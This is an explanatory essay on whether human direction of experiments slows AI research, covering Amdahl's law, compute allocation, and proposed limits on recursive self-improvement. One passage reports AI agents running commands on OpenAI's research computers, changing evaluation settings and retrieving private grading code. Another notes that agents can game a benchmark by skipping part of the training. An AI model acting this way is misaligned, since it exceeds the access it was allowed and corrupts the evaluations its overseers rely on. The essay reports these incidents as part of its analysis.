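# Does human choice of experiments slow AI research?

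## How AI research is done and where people make the choices

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper and safer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do it at the largest scale. Their staff train large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text), look for the models' weaknesses, and search for ways to improve the next model. AI systems now do much of this work. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

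People still make most of the choices in AI research. Anthropic divides the work into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking what to try next. Anthropic says Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but remains well behind them at choosing goals. This is roughly the order that the researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected, since they thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

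Direction-setting means deciding which problems to work on, which experiments to run, and when to stop or continue. People do more of it as they become more senior. At Anthropic, a new employee might get a broken export button to fix, a more experienced one might have to find out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter.

People who study AI progress disagree about whether this arrangement slows research much. If human direction is the bottleneck, handing it to AI would make progress much faster. If the main limits are computing power and the time that tests take, research would go about as fast whoever chose the experiments. This matters for policy because several groups want rules that keep people in charge of AI research, and judging such rules requires some idea of how much they would slow it.

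### One idea on its way into a model

The research group Epoch AI has published the most detailed breakdown of AI research work. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, but its entries on computer research are far too broad to show what AI does in a laboratory. So Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at frontier companies (those that build the most capable models) and sorts them into six phases. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the taxonomy, names the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

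Take an invented but ordinary idea. A researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training data put worked mathematics problems earlier.

Someone has to decide whether each idea is worth testing, and most of this work is rejecting ideas. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

*Design.* The researcher plans to train two small models that differ only in the order of their data. She also picks a measure, which could be pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a gauge of how well a raw model compresses text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of its training. She would need a different measure for an idea about reinforcement learning, the later stage that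 teaches a model to solve problems and write code, because pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. A poor choice of measure can lead researchers to reject a good idea.

The build stage consists of writing the code and preparing the data. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code, now do a great deal of this work.

*Run.* The two models train. A small test may take one command, but a large one needs monitoring. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who monitor big training runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene ad hoc. Epoch AI's version of this phase also includes keeping the chips working and the public service running.

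The researcher then analyses the results. Suppose the new order gives a slightly lower loss. She has to judge whether the gain is real, or whether it came from chance or from a setting that happened to suit one of the two models.

*Communicate.* She writes a memo, and colleagues decide whether the idea gets more chips.

If an idea works on a small model, researchers repeat the process with a bigger one. Laboratories start small because small tests cost less. Ted Moskovitz, who heads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, explains in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the team exists largely to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the computing power. But small results can mislead. In one Anthropic project, agents found a method that let a weaker model supervise a stronger one very well, but it did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. Laboratories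 therefore run larger tests, up to frontier-scale experiments, which are close in size to the biggest current models. An idea that passes these tests can go into the main training run, along with many other changes that might interfere with it, and a mistake at that stage spoils a very expensive model.

So people make a series of choices about a single idea: whether to start, what to compare, whether to trust the result, whether to scale up, whether to include the change, and at every stage whether to give up. Skill at picking experiments that turn out to be worth running is called research taste. Epoch AI separated out the tasks that seem to need it, such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

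The share of choices that people must make varies from project to project. In the supervision project just mentioned, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. This worked because the problem had a clear score, whereas making the next model better involves many scores that partly conflict.

The taxonomy has limits. Epoch AI's staff built it from a literature review and brainstorming, and they say future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover. The taxonomy is still a good description of how laboratories do research in 2026.

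### What the loop uses up and what it produces

Laboratories use computing power mainly to test ideas (experiment compute), to train the model they will release (final training), and to answer users' requests (serving, which the industry calls inference). All three draw on much the same stock of chips, so chips that are serving users are unavailable for experiments. Serving is awkward to cut because it also brings in the money that buys chips.

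Managers decide how to split computing capacity among uses such as research, training and inference, well above the level of any single experiment. Outsiders have had trouble seeing this split. Epoch AI estimates how much capacity five leading developers devote to these three uses, and Chan and colleagues want companies to track the split and governments to collect the figures confidentially. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company proposes to report, and gives a snapshot of its own figures.

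A laboratory that runs short of compute can also buy more, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. But if the leading companies come to hold most of the world's chips, they can add compute only about as fast as factories make new ones.

The loop uses chips and labour to produce algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives more capability from the same computing power. If the reordered mathematics problems let a model reach its old level with half the training compute, training has become twice as efficient. Developers can also get a better model by spending more compute on an unchanged method, and in practice they do both. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that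 researchers supply the ideas and the code, compute runs the tests, and neither achieves much without the other. Much of the disagreement over human choice is about how far a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

### Slow choices and poor choices

Human choice could slow this loop because people take too long to choose experiments or because they choose bad ones. These two problems are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

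Decision delay is time lost while work waits for a person to choose. If a small test finishes at six in the evening and the researcher looks at it at nine the next morning, the delay is fifteen hours. Delays are worse when people are scarce, since one person who directs twenty agents can read only one report at a time. To measure decision delay, a laboratory needs to record how long finished results sit unread and whether the chips are idle meanwhile. The idleness matters as much as the wait, because a team with a long queue of approved experiments can keep its chips busy overnight, although any experiment that depends on the unread result still has to wait.

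People can slow AI research in ways other than choosing experiments. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck as agents write more of it, but the reviewers are checking work after the experiment has been chosen. A rule that required people to set research directions could still let machines do all the code review.

Choice quality is how much the chosen experiments yield compared with those another chooser would have picked. It can't be measured by timing the research. The natural test is to give a person and an AI system the same starting point and compute budget, run the experiments each chooses, and compare their progress. Such comparisons take a lot of resources, but ordinary records can't replace them because they contain no results for the experiments a laboratory decided not to run. Asking a judge which of two proposals looks better takes far fewer resources,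 but it measures how promising the proposals look, not how much they would yield.

Decision delay can only slow research down, but the quality of people's choices could slow it down or speed it up, depending on whether AI systems or researchers have better taste in experiments. Hiring more staff, adding overnight shifts or approving experiments in batches would shorten the delay but do very little to improve the choices.

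### Rules that would keep people in charge

An autonomy rule allows AI to help with AI research only while people direct it. The rule is motivated by worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at this than the last. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that could design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. Fortune (2026) uses it more broadly, for AI systems that take over meaningful parts of the work, which is arguably already happening at the leading laboratories.

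An early rule on AI autonomy came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Signatories of the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's report on the meeting, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Approval might mean a signature at the end, but assistance means that people do some of the work, and the signatories did not specify how much.

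*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would bar developers from designing AI systems so that they can "autonomously self-improve". Its backers include faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive advocacy organisations, according to Hardin (2026), who announced it for the Future of Life Institute on 4 March. The scope of the ban depends on what "autonomously" means. The declaration would also let people choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, so a laboratory might argue that agents which pick experiments under a human mandate are not autonomous.

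Other proposals are similar to an autonomy rule but are not one. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to ban models that recursively self-improve, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. How much human-led research it would cover depends on how the bill defines recursive self-improvement. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe, with a common threshold that independent bodies verify. The participants in a July 2026 assembly in Rome wanted to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement where people lack the means to monitor and halt it, according to Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates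 Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A laboratory could meet that condition while AI chose every experiment, provided that someone monitored the process and could stop it.

Epoch AI's taxonomy helps define what an autonomy rule forbids. Epoch AI's staff use it to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task and a person still makes the decisions. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Any autonomy rule would keep direction-setting below 5. Whether the rule allows level 4 or stops at 3 could greatly change how much it slows research, because people mostly accept the AI's choices at 4 but treat them only as suggestions at 3.

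### The cost as a ratio

The slowdown from an autonomy rule is the pace of research without the rule divided by the pace with it. A ratio of 1 means the rule does not slow research, and a ratio of 2 means it halves the pace. Pace means algorithmic progress per month, with the same chips in both cases. Pace differs from the labour speed-up, which is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI. A researcher who writes code four times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

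A toy model shows how decision delay and choice quality enter the ratio. Suppose that experiments run one after another. Each takes a time $w$ to build, run and analyse, plus a wait $d$ for a person to choose the next one, and yields an average gain $q$. Now let an AI system choose instantly, with an average gain $q'$. The ratio is

$$\frac{q'/w}{q/(w+d)} = \frac{q'}{q}\times\frac{w+d}{w}.$$

The first factor is choice quality and the second is decision delay. If the choosers are equally good, only delay matters, and it can be measured as the ratio of total time to running time. For a frontier-scale experiment that runs for sixty days and is followed by two days of meetings, the ratio is 62/60, or about 1.03. For a one-hour test, the ratio is 16 if the researcher doesn't see the result until fifteen hours later, the next morning.

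Laboratories run many experiments at once, which sharply reduces the delay factor wherever other approved work can run overnight. This doesn't change the first factor, because mediocre experiments can keep the chips as busy as good ones. The ratio should also rarely fall much below 1, even if AI systems choose badly, because without a rule a laboratory can still leave the choosing to people. As agents shorten the building and the analysis, $w$ shrinks toward the running time of the experiment, so the same wait for a human decision takes up a larger share of every round and the delay factor rises.

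## The case that human direction is what holds research back

People who think human direction is the main thing slowing AI research point to the growing share of each round of research that human decisions take up. The strongest case comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that research can only go as fast as its slowest stage, so once AI does most of the work, the steps that people have kept become the bottleneck. Each further step handed to AI then speeds research up more than the last, and a company that holds back forgoes more and more speed. They intend this as a warning, and expect competition to push companies into handing over the remaining steps too.

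OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar but milder forecast that the tasks hardest to automate will take a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up. Very little of what the company's coding agents write is high-level planning.

### Amdahl's law

The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in a 1967 paper about machines with many processors. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part originally took, so the parts that stay slow limit how much faster the whole process can get.

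Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 5 spent setting the direction and 95 on everything else. If AI makes everything else 20 times faster, the 95 days fall to 4.75. People still need 5 days to set the direction, so the project takes 9.75 days, which is about 10 times faster than before. If AI also set the direction 20 times faster, the project would take 5 days, which is 20 times faster than before. Keeping people in charge of 5% of the original work therefore makes the project take 1.95 times as long.

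In general, if direction-setting takes a share $p$ of the original time and AI makes the rest $s$ times faster, research speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/s}.$$

Handing over direction too would give a speed-up of $s$. Dividing $s$ by the expression above gives the cost of keeping people, which is $1+p(s-1)$. This cost keeps growing as AI improves, even though the people do exactly what they did before. With $p$ at 5%:

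| AI speeds up its tasks by | Speed-up if people direct | Speed-up if AI directs too | Cost of keeping people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 times | 10.3 | 20 | 1.95 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 100 | 5.95 |

The second column can never pass 20, because the 5 days of human direction remain even if everything else becomes instant.

The same arithmetic explains why Pistillo and colleagues expect each step of automation to bring a larger speedup than the last. If a process has ten equally long stages and AI can do each one 20 times faster, automating the first stage makes the whole process about 10% faster. Automating the tenth, when the other nine are already automated, nearly triples its speed.

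So far this counts only the delay caused by human direction. If AI systems also had better research taste than people, they would get more out of the same computing power, and keeping people in charge of direction would slow research even more. But the example favors this case by assuming that the steps happen strictly one after another and that AI speeds up everything except direction, including the running of experiments.

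### Anthropic's bottlenecks and its three futures

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck as a result. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code.

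The law predicts this pattern, but reviewing work is separate from setting its direction, and AI is already taking over review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

Anthropic's surplus of ideas is more relevant, because somebody has to decide which of them to drop. But Anthropic doesn't say why the ideas are waiting. Human choice is holding research back if nobody has had time to sort them. If people have already sorted them and the good ones are waiting for chips, the constraint is compute.

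Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. Scaling up models might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chips and energy might run short. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely and includes it for completeness. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that he expects AI progress to speed up in the coming years.

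In the second future, efficiency gains compound. AI does most of the development work, while people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading here, and it expects Amdahl's law to apply, with the work left to people limiting the overall speedup. The third future is full recursive self-improvement. People move mostly into oversight and verification, and the pace depends entirely on how much compute the AI systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently.

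An autonomy rule would, in effect, keep laboratories in the second future. How much slower research would be than in the third future depends on how far research led by people falls short of what the chips would allow. If people already use the chips fully for good experiments, research would move at about the same speed in both futures.

Anthropic's description of the second future is also hard to square with a fixed 5% share for direction. It imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if direction takes up less than 1% of the original work, and a thousandfold gain requires less than 0.1%. So Anthropic must expect people to direct each piece of work with much less effort than they do today. (These are gains in output per person, which could be much larger than any gain in the pace of AI progress.)

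### Agents that work through the night

A person who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, or 76% of the time. Agents can work through all of those hours, and companies can add agents much faster than they can hire people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents' hours had only overtaken employees' in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article on the study. At six to one, an employee who only supervised could give ten minutes to each hour of agent work.

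The ratio of agent to human work is rising elsewhere too. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort per human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 by November.

When many agents depend on a few people, the agents mostly wait. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic was spent waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) cites the same study's calculation that someone in engineering or research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones, so people also have to work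 out which requests matter.

Some researchers have concluded that their own involvement was holding their research back. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a team that expected the best results to come from a tight loop in which people supplied the ideas, direction and judgement. The team built several generations of tools for this and checked every result before the work moved on. Meanwhile, the models had become able to do the work without the tools. This is one team's experience, in a field other than machine learning.

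The waiting figures are weak evidence about research speed. Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. While a session is idle, the hardware that runs the model can serve someone else. The session may be waiting for a person to choose the next experiment, but it may also be waiting for them to approve a small edit or come back from lunch.

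Public data suggest that long absences account for most of the waiting. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses records of coding-agent sessions, found that waiting for people took up 91.6% of session time, a larger share than at Anthropic. But the median reply in SyFI TraceLab's data came after about 86 seconds, and nine in ten came within about 15 minutes. The average wait was around 40 minutes because a few people left sessions open for hours or days, and one came back after a month. The slowest tenth of replies must therefore account for at least about two thirds of the waiting. Queued experiments can fill many of these long absences.

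Adding more agents also helps less than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project needs ways to divide work among many researchers and combine the results. Today's tools for this limit how much research effort a project can absorb, so past some point extra agents add little, whoever directs them. According to the article, though, these tools have usually improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of research effort was the bigger constraint.

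The argument from numbers shows that people can't follow everything their agents do. Whether this slows research depends on how much of their agents' work people need to follow.

### If most progress is incremental

Anthropic itself offers an argument against putting too much weight on human direction. Its essay says that sudden insights rarely move AI forward. There have been a few, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's leading models) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, but they arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic makes this argument to answer people who think AI can't drive progress without good judgement, but it counts equally against the view that human judgement is the main obstacle.

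If most progress comes from this routine, being very good at choosing experiments usually gives little advantage. Replacing people with AI systems that have better taste would then gain little between big ideas, which considerably weakens the argument that people hold research back by choosing worse experiments. Better taste could still matter for rare ideas, since finding the next Transformer a year early could outweigh many weeks in which it made little difference. Anthropic's early tests of Claude's judgement give some reason to think that AI systems will get better at choosing.

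The claim that human direction causes delays still holds, and the argument may even strengthen it. An obvious decision has to wait until a person is available, even though an AI system could have made it at once. But people can make obvious decisions in advance. Before leaving for the day, a researcher can tell her agents to double the model's size if the loss falls by a certain amount and to drop the idea if it doesn't, and they can follow those instructions overnight.

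How often people must step in therefore matters a great deal. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents a system for automated research, similarly argues that approval at every step wipes out the efficiency gains of automation, that full automation lowers quality at critical points, and that human expertise is worth most at a few important decisions. One of the system's modes stops just three times, for a person to check the choice of literature, the design of the experiment and the final result. A rule requiring three human decisions per project would take much less time than one requiring thirty.

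### People who do nothing but direct

Anthropic also argues that each person can direct far more research once they stop doing the other parts of it themselves. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a small percentage of the work.

In the worked example, a project took 9.75 days because the researcher spent 5 days directing it and did nothing during the 4.75 days her agents needed for everything else. In practice she would direct a second project while the agents worked, and so finish one project for every 5 days of directing. That is 20 times the old rate, which matches the fully automated version and removes the factor-of-two gap.

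The slowdown returns in some circumstances. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, running a second project doesn't speed up the first, which still takes 9.75 days instead of 5. A laboratory with spare chips could also run many AI directors at once, but it has a limited number of researchers. And the speedup still has a ceiling of 20. If AI did its tasks 100 times faster, the researcher would still need 5 days to direct each project, while an AI director would finish the whole project in one. Keeping people as directors would then make research five times slower, only slightly less than the factor of six in the table.

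A company can raise the limit set by human direction by hiring more people who direct research well, or by reducing the direction each project needs. Anthropic seems to be doing both. Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement. According to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that people no longer make the smaller decisions along the way, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

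The evidence is mixed on whether each person can keep directing more work. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more compute than the year before. In the same report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and technical staff who don't manage people spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If each project needs more coordination as the number of agents increases, the human share of the work could grow, which would lower the limit on how much agents can speed up research.

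The example's other generous assumption, that AI speeds up everything except direction, is a bigger problem for the case. Amdahl's law doesn't identify which part of a process is slow, and people use it to argue for opposite conclusions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies it to science in general, where reading the literature and forming hypotheses might take 5% of a project's time. Making those tasks 100 times faster would save less than 5% of the total, because the physical and institutional work would take just as long.

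AI research also involves slow physical work, in its training runs. Suppose that 50 of the project's 100 days are spent running experiments, and that AI can't shorten them. Direction still takes 5 days, and AI makes the remaining 45 days of work 20 times faster. The project takes 57.25 days with people directing and 52.5 with AI directing as well. Keeping people in charge then makes the project 9% longer, whereas in the original example it made the project twice as long.

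## The case that computing power and testing set the pace

An agent can now turn an idea into working code within hours, but a laboratory still has to find out whether the idea works. Testing it takes chips, and a training run lasts as long whether a person or an AI system chose it. People who think compute sets the pace therefore expect that a laboratory would still spend most of its time waiting for results even if it handed every decision to AI. Anthropic gives this view some support in its June essay, which also supplied much of the case against human direction. It writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast experiments run, how many can run at once and how soon the results arrive.

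### Adding the wait to Amdahl's law

If the same 100-day project still needs 5 days of direction but spends 30 days rather than 50 waiting for experiments to run, 65 days of other work remain. AI does that work 20 times faster, in 3.25 days. With people directing, the project takes 38.25 days, about 2.6 times faster than the original 100. If AI directs as well, the 5 days of direction shrink to a quarter of a day and the project takes 33.5 days, about 3.0 times faster than the original. Keeping people directing makes the project 14% longer than it would be if AI directed.

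The wait also puts a ceiling on the cost of keeping people. If direction takes a share $p$ of the original time, waiting takes a share $c$, and AI does everything else $s$ times faster, the cost is

$$\frac{p+c+(1-p-c)/s}{c+(1-c)/s}.$$

As $s$ grows, this ratio approaches $1+p/c$. In the example, if all the other work were instant, the project would take 35 days with people directing it and 30 without, so human direction can never slow it by more than a factor of 1.17.

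| AI speeds up its tasks by | Speed-up if people direct | Speed-up if AI directs too | Cost of keeping people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.09 |
| 20 times | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| 100 times | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.16 |

Without the wait, keeping people to direct the project made it almost 6 times as long when other work was sped up 100 times. The 30% share for waiting is only an assumption, though, and the most that keeping people could lengthen the project depends heavily on it. If waiting took 5% of the original time, the same as direction, keeping people could double the project's length.

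A shortage of chips can also keep slow human decisions from delaying research. If a laboratory's researchers can choose 300 tests a month but its chips can run only 100, a rule that humans must choose the tests slows the laboratory only if AI would have picked a better 100.

Some single training runs take months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. More chips can shorten such a run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the one before.

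### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills as that person but thinking 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra chips of their own.

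Most of the five said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Another listed many things the copies could improve, including model design and the choice of training data, but said the copies would still need compute to test each change.

The researchers expected progress to go roughly 2 to 20 times faster, and they stressed how unsure they were. The most cautious thought three years of progress would take two years, and thirty would take ten. The boldest thought sixty years of progress would take three. They also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. One expected the copies to make three years of progress in under four months, but to need three or four years to make ten years of progress. Another expected the speedup to grow, with three years of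 progress taking one year and ten taking one or two.

Part of the disagreement was about what would happen once the copies had made the easy improvements. One researcher expected smaller and smaller gains from better algorithms unless compute also increased. Another expected a discovery on the scale of the Transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

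These estimates imply that an autonomy rule would slow research by very different amounts. With 900 times the labour, almost everything except the waiting becomes nearly instant, so the share of the original time that labour can't shorten is about half if research goes 2 times faster and about 5% if it goes 20 times faster. If direction took 5% of the original time, keeping people in charge of it would make research take about 10% longer in the first case and twice as long in the second. So people can agree that compute is the main bottleneck and still disagree about whether human direction slows research much.

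The interviews record opinions from early 2024. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The five were also imagining a scenario far from their own experience. At the time, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Anthropic had a model that could complete 12-hour tasks. Because the copies in the scenario were only as skilled as the people they replaced, it can't show what would happen if AI had better research taste than people.

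### Where the chips go

Laboratories spend far more on experiments and other development work than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of this went on final training runs for released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and unreleased models.

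The OpenAI estimate is rough. It relies on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, and those documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. They showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled the research figure. But the pattern also holds at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimate that final training made up 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

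More recent figures show how much compute goes to research as a whole, but don't separate experiments from final training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing lists a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

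Tests are clearly expensive, and companies think they are worth the money, but people's choices may still have a large effect. If about nine-tenths of research compute goes on things other than the final model, someone who chose experiments better could improve a lot of spending. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments use chips less fully than final training does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Faster engineering could recover some of the lost chip time, and so could faster decisions wherever chips sit idle until somebody picks the next run.

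In September 2026, OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" for progress and said it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In the same article, OpenAI said it expected the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and it didn't rank the two limits.

OpenAI also published some evidence that its researchers have more experiments than they have chips to run them on. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. One would expect this if many worthwhile experiments were waiting for chips. However, a team with free chips can nearly always find something to run, and OpenAI didn't report whether the substitute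 work was as valuable.

Laboratories respond to a shortage of chips by buying more. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This growth makes it hard to tell how much of any recent acceleration comes from AI. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed an estimated 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for tests, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. The exact split depends on how well labour and compute can replace each other.

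If compute sets the pace, a government that wants to slow AI down should limit chips and worry less about who chooses the experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capabilities research to uses such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) by about a year.

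### Finding out whether an idea worked

When a run finishes, researchers still have to measure what it achieved, and better measurements often take more compute. Most tests of AI agents limit how much compute an agent can use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that raising these limits changed agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. A researcher who wants to know whether a new method helps agents on 12-hour tasks may miss the benefit if she stops every test after an hour. If she lets the tests run to the end, each comparison can take half a day and use chips that other experiments need.

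Results are also noisy. Ted Moskovitz, the Anthropic scaling researcher, told Air Street Press that controlled experiments are hard to run because too many variables are always changing at once. Repeating a test reduces the random error in the average result only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. This matters a great deal if most progress consists of small improvements. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that many people are already good at selecting experiments, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can become.

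Generating more ideas adds to the testing a laboratory must do. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, 10 of which help, and a cheap test wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. About 50 useless changes then pass along with, at best, the 10 good ones. The laboratory has to test these up to about 60 changes again, probably on larger models. AI could generate another 1,000 ideas very quickly, but sorting them would take as much compute as sorting the first 1,000.

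Agents can also learn to satisfy a measure without making real progress. Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. AI improves fastest on tasks like this because the score is clear and arrives quickly. The checks are needed because an agent could make the program faster by leaving out part of the training. Nobody knows how to write checks that good for a goal such as "make the next model a better researcher".

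In July, five AI agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The episode delayed research because OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

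Scientists in other fields report a similar shift in their bottleneck from having ideas to testing them. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown over the past two years, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, a lead author told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The survey may include too many frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. Testing should delay AI research less than biology, because AI experiments run on computers and agents can start them at any hour.

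### Smaller and better-chosen tests

The main reply to all this is that laboratories can adapt to scarce compute by getting more out of each test. They can run an idea on a smaller model, stop a failing run early, or think harder about the design before using any chips. Forethought's interviewers asked about two of these options directly. The researchers estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go:

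| Researcher | If tests were smaller wherever possible | If tests were better designed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% faster | 15% faster |
| Second | A bigger gain than from fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | A smaller gain than from fixing all bugs |
| Third | 10 times faster | 2 to 4 times faster |
| Fourth | "Massively" faster | 2 to 5 times faster |
| Fifth | 15% to 20% faster | 10% to 15% faster |

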